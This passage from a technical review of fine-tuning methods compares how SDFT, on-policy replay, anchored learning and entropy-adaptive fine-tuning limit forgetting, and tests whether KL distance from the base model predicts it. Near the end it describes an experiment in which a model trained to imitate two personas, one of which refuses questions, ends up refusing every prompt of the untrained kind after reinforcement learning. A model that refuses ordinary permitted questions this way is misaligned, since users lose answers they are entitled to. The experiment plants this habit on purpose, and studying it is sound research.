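This mixture of student-written openings and teacher-weighted tokens is neither direction of KL between whole answers. The teacher would have to write the openings for it to be the forward KL. Because the loss at each token is a forward KL, a mode-seeking loss doesn't explain the low forgetting of SDFT as originally run.

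SDFT's target is the model's own behaviour after reading a demonstration, which may be much closer to the base model than the demonstration is. Suppose the base model, when shown how to complete the square, gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.10, C 0.35 and W 0.10. This teacher is right 90% of the time and is 0.56 nats from the base, whereas SFT on the same demonstrations had moved 1.85 nats by the time it reached 92%. But the nearest policy with the teacher's success rate would be only 0.23 nats away. *iSDFT* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that SDFT puts learning the new task first, because it treats the teacher as the complete solution at every token when it could use it only as a direction of improvement.

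The teacher also changes during training. In the tool-use run that Joshi and colleagues selected, with $\alpha=0.01$ and about 250 updates, the base model's share of the teacher's averaged weights falls to about 8% by the end. By then, nothing in the loss keeps the student close to the original base model.

In practice, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) keeps the model close enough to the base model to preserve its old skills. Across the three new skills in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the model averaged between 64.5% and 65.4% on six earlier benchmarks after training, compared with 65.5% before. Joshi and colleagues later found that well-tuned SFT came close to SDFT, except on the bar exam.

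### On-policy replay

Replay is an old remedy for forgetting in which a model learning a new task also trains on some examples from earlier ones. These examples normally carry their original answers, which the model may never have given in that form. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replace those answers with ones the model generates. After each task, the current model answers prompts from all the earlier tasks, a scorer ranks the answers, and the best go into a small buffer. The next round of SFT mixes this buffer with the new task's demonstrations and leaves the loss unchanged.

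They trained three models on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying opinions, summarising meetings and completing code. Each task had 5,000 training examples. The buffer was 1% of that size, so 50 examples represented all the earlier tasks. Each cell shows the final average score, followed by the average drop in score on each task from when the model learned it to the end of the sequence.

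| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.0 / 13.9 | 58.3 / 10.9 | 50.8 / 17.1 |
| Replay with original answers | 62.6 / 4.3 | 65.9 / 3.4 | 58.3 / 5.4 |
| SDFT | 61.2 / 1.0 | 64.6 / 1.2 | 57.0 / 1.3 |
| On-policy replay, scored by task metric | 65.5 / 2.3 | 68.1 / 2.0 | 61.9 / 2.9 |
| On-policy replay, scored by confidence | 65.1 / 2.1 | 67.8 / 1.8 | 61.5 / 2.7 |

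On-policy replay reduced forgetting by almost half compared with ordinary replay. With a 10% buffer, it still led to less forgetting (0.7 points against 1.4), but the final scores were nearly equal, so its advantage is greatest when the buffer is tiny.

SDFT forgot least but learned less, mainly because it scored 27.8 on meeting summaries with Qwen2.5, compared with 59.7 for ordinary replay. This may not be a fair test of SDFT. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe their version as the SFT loss plus a KL term that keeps the model close to a teacher copy, whereas the original SDFT has no separate SFT loss. They also used the same learning rate for every method.

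A further test replaced the best-scoring answers in a 10% buffer with the worst-scoring ones from the same batch of samples. The loss rose from 0.7 to 3.5 points, which is worse than replaying the original answers. The study's abstract credits the on-policy distribution and plays down answer quality, but this test changed only the quality. It shows that a model's own samples can do harm when they are unfiltered.

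**The KL bound.** Chen, Zhu and colleagues also bound how far one update on the replayed answers can move the model on old prompts. The KL divergence between the models before and after a small step has no first-order term, so for a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g$ it is about

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,g^\top F g\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\sigma_{\max}\,\|g\|^2$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix and $\sigma_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. If $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, then $\|g\|^2$ is at most $2L$ times the loss. Let $\ell_{\max}$ be the highest loss on any replayed answer. The KL is then at most

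$$L\,\sigma_{\max}\,\eta^2\,\ell_{\max}$$

plus smaller terms. Answers that the model considers likely have a low loss, so keeping only those lowers the bound. Scoring by confidence does this directly. For scoring by task metric, the argument has to assume that correct answers also tend to be likely.

The bound covers only the replayed part of each batch. The new task's demonstrations can still move the model any distance, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Minimising the bound alone would even mean emptying the buffer, since there would then be no replayed answers to move the model. It is also doubtful that a small KL implies little forgetting. For small updates, KL shrinks with the square of the update's size, while the change in loss generally shrinks only in proportion to that size, unless the model is already at a minimum of the old tasks' loss.

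A simpler part of their analysis explains the benefit better. On average, the gradient on replayed answers is the gradient of $D(q\|\pi)$, where $q$ is the previous checkpoint restricted to its high-scoring answers. When the demonstrations push the model away from $q$, the replayed answers pull it back. The penalty on base-written text that Marek and colleagues tested works the same way. But replay pulls the model towards the previous checkpoint, and only on old prompts, so it does nothing to keep answers to the new task near the original base model.

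### A penalty or a moving target

The most direct way to keep SFT close to the base model is to add a KL penalty to its loss, but the results have been uneven. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, tried this on mathematics. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the drop in general ability from 4.6 points to 1.5. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion, it reduced the mathematics gain from 22.7 points to 9.8, and general ability fell slightly more than without the penalty. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, attribute these problems to a permanent conflict between the demonstrations and the fixed base model, which pull the model in opposite directions and do so more strongly as it learns.

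Their alternative, anchored learning, moves the target along with the model. It first runs ordinary SFT and freezes the result, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. It then returns to the base model and repeats two operations. One sets a target, the "anchor", partway between the current model and the SFT model, and the other trains the current model to match that target's token probabilities on the demonstration texts. Averaging the probabilities gives

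$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_t+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{SFT}},\qquad D(q_t\|\pi_t)\le\alpha\,D(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\|\pi_t)$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, each target is at most half as far from the current model as the SFT model is. By default the method averages logits instead of probabilities, which has a similar bound. In tests on medical calculations, the model kept more of its general ability with averaged logits but learned the task better with averaged probabilities.

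These bounds limit how far the model moves in each round, but not in total. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model fits every averaged-probability target exactly, it converges to the SFT model. After the five rounds they normally use, its probabilities would be a mixture of 31/32 SFT model and 1/32 base. If the SFT model always gives answer C, this mixture lies 2.77 nats from the base, only slightly closer than the SFT model's 3.00. The practical benefit must therefore come from something the exact calculation leaves out, such as imperfect fits, smaller disturbances to shared parameters, or soft targets that still give some probability to the model's own preferred tokens.

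On iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems, the method taught the task thoroughly. The table compares it with SFT at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the standard rate. Each cell gives accuracy on iGSM, then the drop in the general average in percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 model | SFT, low learning rate | Anchored learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.4% / 7.8 | 95.0% / 5.7 |
| 3B | 93.0% / 7.5 | 93.6% / 3.8 |
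| 7B | 97.0% / 8.2 | 96.8% / 5.8 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the comparison with SFT at the standard learning rate, which degraded general performance by over 53%. Most of anchored learning's improvement over that baseline comes from lowering the learning rate. Anchoring saves another 2 to 4 points, but takes 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as standard SFT.

### Confident conflicts

Diao and colleagues keep the target the same but change how much each token counts. They compared demonstrations with the model's own answers and found many tokens in the demonstrations that had low probability and low entropy. At these positions, which they call "confident conflicts", the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and the demonstration has a different one. Such conflicts are rare in a model's own samples because a token with nearly all the probability is almost always the one sampled.

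Leaving out the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting. But hard cut-offs also discard some of what the model needs to learn. In a related test, dropping the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy left the 4-billion-parameter model at 65.6% on mathematics, down from 68.3% before training.

Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), therefore weights each token gradually:

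$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the model's 20 likeliest next tokens, and dividing by $\ln 20$ puts the weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the demonstration's token has a probability of 0.05. If one other token has the remaining 0.95, the weight is 0.07, and the push on the demonstration token's logit falls from 0.95 to 0.06. If 20 tokens have 0.05 each, the weight is 1 and the push stays at 0.95. A rule based only on the token's probability would give both cases the same weight.

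The cells below give the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on three general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 22.7 / 3.2 | 21.7 / 1.1 |
| GLM4 9B, mathematics | 5.6 / 6.0 | 4.9 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, mathematics | 1.1 / 4.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking, medicine | 1.0 / 4.8 | 1.1 / 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, tool use | 0.9 / 6.3 | 0.3 / 3.6 |

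EAFT caused less forgetting in every case. But only the 32-billion-parameter model learned much, so its row is the best evidence that EAFT protects old abilities without blocking new ones. In the other rows, SFT did a lot of damage for very little gain, which suggests that gentler settings might have done just as well.

The method fits the conjecture that demonstrations do most harm through tokens to which the model assigns low probability, but such tokens seem fairly safe to learn where the model's prediction was already uncertain. Diao and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test whether EAFT also reduces the KL distance from the base model.

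### What each method needs

| Method | Data | Way to judge answers | Sampling from the model | Reported extra cost over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | prompts | yes | once | not given |
| Iterative-SFT | prompts | yes | every epoch | not given |
| SDFT | demonstrations | no | every step | about 1.9 times the training compute |
| On-policy replay | demonstrations and old prompts | task metric or the model's confidence | once per task | small next to training |
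| Anchored learning | demonstrations | no | none | 1.5 to 2 times |
| EAFT | demonstrations | no | none | negligible |

Methods that train a model only on its own correct answers can't teach it a task it never solves. If the base model succeeds on 1% of attempts at a prompt, five samples have only a 5% chance of including a correct answer, so the model usually learns nothing from that prompt under Self-SFT. Training on demonstrations doesn't have this limit, but SDFT avoids it only if the model can use a demonstration in its prompt.

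Methods that rely on the model's confidence fail when the model is confidently wrong. In on-policy replay, scoring answers by confidence let fluent wrong answers into the buffer on one set of arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5 scored 59.6% on them after training, compared with 67.7% when answers were selected using the task's own metric. EAFT has the same weakness. If a developer wants to correct an error that the model makes with high confidence, the tokens that contain the correction are confident conflicts, and EAFT gives them almost no weight.

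## Does a smaller KL distance mean less forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues make a specific claim about KL distance and forgetting. They take the forward KL from the base and average it over prompts from the new task:

$$K_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

According to the proposed "empirical forgetting law", $K_{\text{new}}$ predicts how much performance the model loses on old tasks, whichever method trained it. This would be useful because a developer can compute $K_{\text{new}}$ during training without any data from the old tasks. It is also surprising that distance on chemistry questions, for example, would predict losses in coding and common sense.

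### The fits

In the digit-parity experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues plotted each network's loss of accuracy on clothing images against its $K_{\text{new}}$ on digits. Networks trained with GRPO fell on the same curve as networks trained on either of the two arbitrary labellings, although the two labellings produced different trade-offs between digit and clothing accuracy. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$).

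For language models, the same kind of fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this can't distinguish noise from the effect of a variable missing from the fit. Noise is still a plausible explanation, given how much sampled KL estimates vary.

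They also tested other measures of change on the digit task, with a quadratic fit for each.

| Measure of change from the base network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the base | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL from the base | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activations, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
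| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The spectral norm of a weight change is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Activations are the values a network computes between input and output.

Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, so the experiment gives only weak grounds for preferring one direction. Both did much better than total variation, perhaps because total variation barely changes once an answer is rare, even though training has to keep changing shared weights to make the answer rarer. In the earlier two-answer example, cutting B's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises total variation from 0.49 to 0.50 but raises forward KL from 1.61 to 3.91.

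This may also mean that $K_{\text{new}}$ partly measures the amount of training. Longer training removes more of the remaining wrong answers, which raises the forward KL, and it can also do more damage to old skills. Many of the points in the digit experiment are checkpoints from the same runs, so they are not independent. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the weights also move farther in longer runs, and measures of weight change fit the data much worse.

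The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting worse than a measurement on digits, which is puzzling. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so for small updates this distance should approximate how far the network's outputs moved on clothing images. The approximation may be poor for large updates. Computing the KL on the clothing images would be an easy way to check this, but their table doesn't include it.

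### Individual training steps

Shenfeld and colleagues also examined single updates. At each step, they computed the gradient of the loss on clothing images, which points in the direction that increases this loss fastest. They took the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the change in the weights. A positive cosine means that the step increased the loss on clothing.

Steps that changed the KL on digits more tended to point more towards forgetting. The cosine ignores the length of a step, so the correlation is not just a result of larger steps having larger effects of every kind. But it was measured in only one small network, and some of it could come from both quantities changing during training.

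### Internal representations

On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 for similarity to the base model's representations, and the SFT model scored 0.56. The score compares how similar the representations of each pair of paragraphs are in the base model and in the trained model, counting only pairs that are near neighbours in both. It stays at 1 if training rotates all the representations together, and falls when paragraphs get new neighbours.

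The activation measures may have predicted forgetting so poorly on the digit task because straight-line distance between activations counts a harmless rotation as a large change. However, Shenfeld and colleagues don't report how well the similarity score predicts forgetting across many runs. Their result shows that SFT disturbed representations more, but not that a larger KL caused this.

### From new prompts to old ones

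A large $K_{\text{new}}$ doesn't necessarily mean forgetting, because training on new prompts can change answers to old ones only through shared parameters. Forgetting is also possible when $K_{\text{new}}$ is small. For example, changing a parameter that affected only old prompts would leave $K_{\text{new}}$ at zero but could destroy old skills.

Let $K_{\text{old}}$ be the same average as $K_{\text{new}}$, taken over prompts from the old tasks. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

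$$K_{\text{new}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\,\delta,\qquad K_{\text{old}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_{\text{old}}\,\delta$$

where $F_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{old}}$ are the Fisher matrices for the two sets of prompts. Suppose a network has two parameters. New prompts have a sensitivity of 1 to the first and 0.01 to the second, and old prompts have the reverse.

| Change in the two parameters | $K_{\text{new}}$ | $K_{\text{old}}$ |
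|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The second update moves the model one fiftieth as far on new prompts and a hundred times as far on old ones.

$K_{\text{new}}$ predicts $K_{\text{old}}$ only if their ratio stays roughly constant across the models being compared. This is more plausible when the models share a base and a task than when either differs, because models trained from the same base on the same task may differ mainly in how far they move in similar directions. A close fit within one experiment therefore doesn't imply a general law.

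A link from $K_{\text{old}}$ to forgetting is easier to prove. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL to total variation. With a reward between 0 and 1 and KL measured over whole answers, it becomes

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}|\le\sqrt{K_{\text{old}}/2}$$

The bound limits the change in old-task accuracy to 10 points at a KL of 0.02 nats, 50 points at 0.5 nats, and 100 points from 2 nats upwards, where it rules nothing out. The KL on long answers can easily exceed 2 nats, so the bound is often too loose to be useful for them. It is also only an upper limit, so a large $K_{\text{old}}$ doesn't always mean forgetting. A model that keeps its right answers but rewrites them in a new style has a large $K_{\text{old}}$ and loses no accuracy.

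Luo and colleagues conclude that $K_{\text{new}}$ can stand in for $K_{\text{old}}$ only when the new and old prompts are similar enough.

### A possible mechanism

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a mechanistic account of why a larger KL on new prompts should disrupt old knowledge. The model by Liang and colleagues, in which SFT picks up a teacher's favourite phrasing, offers one. Their formula for a single SFT step implies that the teacher's taste changes the score of token $a$ on old prompts by an average of

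$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a)-\frac1M\right)\mu_{\text{new}}\cdot\mu_{\text{old}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and $\mu_{\text{old}}$ are the average prompts of the two tasks. If these point in similar directions, a preference learned on new prompts carries over to old ones. If they are at right angles, the average effect is zero, although individual old prompts can still be affected.

The same model shows that a larger KL distance does not always mean more forgetting. With exact gradients and no initial style preference, reinforcement learning keeps lowering the probability of the wrong meaning, so $K_{\text{new}}$ grows without limit, but the error on the old task stays at zero. $K_{\text{new}}$ combines the KL from correcting mistakes, which is harmless in this model, with the KL from changing the proportions among correct answers, which can cause forgetting.

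*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of on-policy self-distillation, compares the teacher's target policy with a policy that has the same success rate but keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The target policy has a larger $K_{\text{new}}$, and the study concludes that it will forget more. But this conclusion assumes the KL–forgetting law, so it isn't evidence for the law.

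### Results from other language models

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average drop on other tasks across 18 models (two base models, three tasks and three methods). A straight line through these points would account for 27% of the variation, much less than the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues got by fitting a curve to their own data.

Part of the difference may come from scale, because Countdown's KL values run into the hundreds and dominate the calculation. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation in the published numbers to 0.62.

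GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop for every model and task, as the law predicts. But without the six GRPO models, the correlation falls to 0.37. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. These GRPO runs also had a KL penalty that the SFT runs lacked.

Comparing SFT on a larger model's answers with Self-SFT, which trains on the base model's own answers, is a harder test. Each cell gives the KL in nats, then the drop in percentage points.

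| Base model and task | Self-SFT | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 |

In four of the six rows, the model with the larger KL forgot less. Some of these differences are small, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so noise could have reversed a few of them. But Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of 3 nats, and less than 1 point after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 35 nats. $K_{\text{new}}$ therefore can't be compared between tasks without some correction.

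**Training on documents.** In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tried to reproduce the relation when models learn new facts from documents. They used 5,000 synthetic news articles and about 3,200 biomedical texts, and measured KL per token to remove the effect of answer length. The table gives the correlation between forgetting and KL on the training domain.

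| Base model and documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting overall, which left less to predict. These results don't confirm the law, but they are too noisy to refute it.

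Perhaps more importantly, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on documents mainly damaged abilities that the model had acquired late, in the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. Benchmark scores that had risen more during that training tended to fall more after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. After training on the news articles, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25 points in mathematics but only 1.4 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A single value of $K_{\text{new}}$ can't predict both losses, so average forgetting depends heavily on which benchmarks are included.

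*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning runs that used GRPO on mathematics at different learning rates, with AdamW and with a newer optimiser called Muon. Forward KL was more closely associated with forgetting than the learning rate or the size of the weight changes. In the researchers' own 1.2-billion-parameter models, a larger KL went with a larger rise in loss on earlier training text. In Qwen3 models, they found no consistent link between KL and scores on other benchmarks.

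The Qwen3 models showed little forgetting for KL to predict. At the best learning rates, their average score on six unrelated benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Even in the smaller models, loss on earlier text rose by at most 0.04 and average benchmark scores barely changed. The experiment supports a link between KL and small changes in loss, but it doesn't show whether KL also predicts declines in ability that a user would notice.

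### Less forgetting at a larger distance

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to directly contradict the idea that a smaller KL distance means less forgetting. When Qwen 2.5 3B was trained on science questions, the reinforcement-learning model forgot less than the SFT model, even though its KL from the base model was larger.

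However, their experiment doesn't test the claim by Shenfeld and colleagues. They measured KL on the retention benchmarks, which gives $K_{\text{old}}$ rather than $K_{\text{new}}$. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model instead of the original one, so they compared the SFT model with itself after further training. That training could restore lost accuracy while moving the outputs still farther from the base. The result is also consistent with the bound by Luo and colleagues, since a large $K_{\text{old}}$ allows forgetting but doesn't require it.

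Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the model's circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a task. They looked at attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To find the heads that matter for a science question, they ran the model on an altered version of the question, for example with the answer options swapped. They then replaced some heads' activations with those from the altered version and searched for a small set of heads whose replacement was enough to change the answer.

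The circuit in the base model included 297 of the model's 576 attention heads. In the runs that learned the new task best, reinforcement learning kept 72.5% of those heads in the circuit and SFT kept 59.0%. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning kept about 68% and SFT about 52%.

Circuit size explains some of that gap. The reinforcement-learning model's circuit had about 296 heads, and a random set of that size would include 51% of the base circuit. The SFT circuit had about 265 heads, for which the chance figure is 46%. Reinforcement learning was therefore 17 points above chance and SFT 6 points above, which reduces the gap from 16 points to 11. The published plot also starts both methods at 100% retention, even though reinforcement learning reportedly began from a model that SFT had already changed.

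The circuits studied handle science questions, which are the new task, so they don't show whether the heads used for coding or common sense survived. Because the study covers only one base model and two methods, it can't show that circuit overlap predicts forgetting better than KL does, but overlap is a reasonable candidate to add to the table of rival predictors.

### Does changing KL change forgetting?

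All the fits so far compare finished models. A high learning rate could increase both KL and forgetting without either causing the other. To find out whether KL itself affects forgetting, researchers have to change KL and measure whether forgetting changes too.

The clearest result again comes from the digit task, where SFT on KL-minimal labels forgot less than reinforcement learning. This method differed from ordinary SFT only in the labels. But labels close to the network's existing outputs also produce smaller gradients, so the weights tend to change less. The experiment shows that training on such labels reduces forgetting, but it doesn't separate the effect of KL distance from the other effects of using them.

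For language models, researchers usually intervene with a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. Chen and colleagues found that removing this penalty from GRPO mostly made no difference. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learn image tasks in sequence. Without the penalty, forgetting under GRPO rose from 20.0 to 22.9 in one setting and from 6.7 to 8.2 in another, but both increases were within the variation between runs. However, if on-policy training already keeps $K_{\text{new}}$ small, removing the penalty may hardly change it, in which case these tests provide little evidence about the law.

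Adding a penalty to SFT ought to be a stronger test, because SFT moves farther from the base model. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried this with a fairly strong penalty. When Qwen 2.5 3B learned from the news articles, the penalty cut the drop in its mathematics score from 13.4 points to 1.1, but the model also learned less, scoring 37.4% on the new facts instead of 44.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same articles, was slightly worse at following instructions with the penalty than with plain fine-tuning. On the biomedical texts, the penalty made Llama worse at instructions, mathematics and code.

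Luo and colleagues compared a penalty on new prompts with a method designed to limit drift on old ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. These tasks have little in common, so $K_{\text{new}}$ should be a poor substitute for $K_{\text{old}}$. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes its update for whole answers.

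| Method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on new prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting here, though less than SFT. At this model size, the penalty cut the average loss from 10.9 points to 6.5. But across the three sizes they tested, Luo and colleagues found that it consistently reduced learning and didn't consistently improve final accuracy.

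Their own method, CPO, has no access to old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises changes to them during later tasks, on the theory that these weights matter most to the old outputs. With CPO, the models had a much smaller $K_{\text{old}}$ than with GSPO and lost only 2.4 points. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost no better than GSPO, so the benefit depended on which weights were protected. CPO lowers $K_{\text{old}}$ only indirectly, by limiting changes to weights. The penalty that Marek and colleagues applied to ordinary text written by the base model acts more directly on KL outside the new task, and it also reduced forgetting.

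The learning-rate experiments could be a good test of $K_{\text{new}}$. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use. With aggressive settings for tool use, SFT made the model forget its chemistry. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it learned tool use and kept its chemistry about as well as self-distillation did. Because the old task is known, researchers could measure KL on both sets of prompts in the same models. If the law holds, the gentler run should have a much smaller KL on tool-use prompts. If the KL is small only on chemistry prompts, then staying close on the old task is what prevents forgetting, and distance on the new task matters much less.

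## What does a solution close to the base model inherit from it?

The KL-minimal solution removes the base model's wrong answers and keeps its correct answers in the same proportions. In the quadratic-equation example, it factorises eight times as often as it completes the square, because the base model did. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't reflect that a teacher might prefer completing the square, which also works when the roots aren't whole numbers.

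Habits that appear in correct answers can also become more common. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and an unwanted habit appears in half of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. The habit then appears in 5% of the base model's answers and 50% of the KL-minimal solution's.

A KL penalty doesn't remove such features. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every answer nonzero probability, so does the best policy under a KL penalty. The paper presents this as protection against losing variety, but the guarantee also covers unwanted answers. Ordinary policy gradient can be worse, since it strengthens whichever correct answer was most likely at the start.

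Whether staying close is useful therefore depends on the base model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model under a strong KL penalty, $\beta=0.3$. On the PantryPlan task, the base model's solutions were already varied (diversity score 0.91) and stayed varied after training (0.93). On another task, MathIR, the same penalty held Pass@8 to 21%, while a method that replays correct solutions found during training reached 82%. At this penalty strength, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 28, so a model that starts at 0.1% accuracy can't exceed 2.7%.

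### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which an inherited habit does obvious harm. They used SFT to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to imitate two characters, "Alice" and "Bob". Every prompt was a multiple-choice question with one of two labels above it, and the same questions appeared under both labels. Alice answers correctly under one label and refuses under the other, and Bob does the reverse. After SFT, the model began about half its answers with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob", regardless of the label. This fine-tuned model is the base model for what follows.

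They then ran GRPO on Alice's prompts only, with a reward of 1 for the correct option. The reward didn't depend on the name, but the model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on Alice's prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on Bob's fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on Bob's prompts had the opposite effect. The original Gemma model had scored 0.65 on these questions, so the trained model is unlikely to have lost the knowledge it needed for Bob's prompts.

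When Alice's share doubled, accuracy rose by less than a factor of two because the researchers tested the model by always taking the likeliest token, which magnifies small imbalances in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60.

We can calculate the KL distance for an ideal version of this mixture. Each answer contains a name, so a model that always chooses Alice gives each of Alice's answers exactly twice its former probability:

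$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\log 2\approx 0.69\ \text{nats}$$

If Alice is always right on her own prompts, no perfectly accurate policy is closer to the base model on those prompts. On Bob's prompts, the distance is also 0.69 nats, but accuracy drops from 50% to zero. You therefore can't tell from KL alone whether the shift in probability helps or does serious damage.

The other direction, $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$, grows without limit as the probability of Bob approaches zero, but it is also the same for both sets of prompts. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a model penalized on $D(\pi\|\pi_0)$ can collapse onto a few familiar answers and incur only a small penalty.

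A policy that chose Alice on her own prompts and behaved as before on Bob's would have had the same reward and the same KL distance on the training prompts. Training probably didn't find that policy because the mixture chose a name regardless of the label, so an update that favoured Alice under one label favoured her under both.

The result held for other models. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

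| Model | Alice's prompts (trained) | Bob's prompts (not trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

The effect also occurs without refusals. In one variant, the unhelpful character gave the option after the correct one, and accuracy on the untrained prompts fell from 40% to 15%. Another variant dropped the labels and used two different question collections. Training on one raised accuracy on that collection from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on the other from 37% to zero.

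A third variant used languages instead of names. The model reasoned in English or Chinese, and each language went with correct answers under one label and refusals under the other. Reinforcement learning under the label where Chinese went with correct answers raised accuracy under that label from 38% to 87%. Under the other label, the share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

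This last run included a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$, which made little difference. The model already reasoned in Chinese on 42% of the training prompts, so doing it on every prompt adds about 0.87 nats of KL divergence. If the penalty applies to whole answers, it subtracts 0.035 from a reward that rose by about 0.49.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted these habits deliberately, and a real base model is unlikely to be split so neatly. Their experiment shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

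### Answers the base model almost never gives

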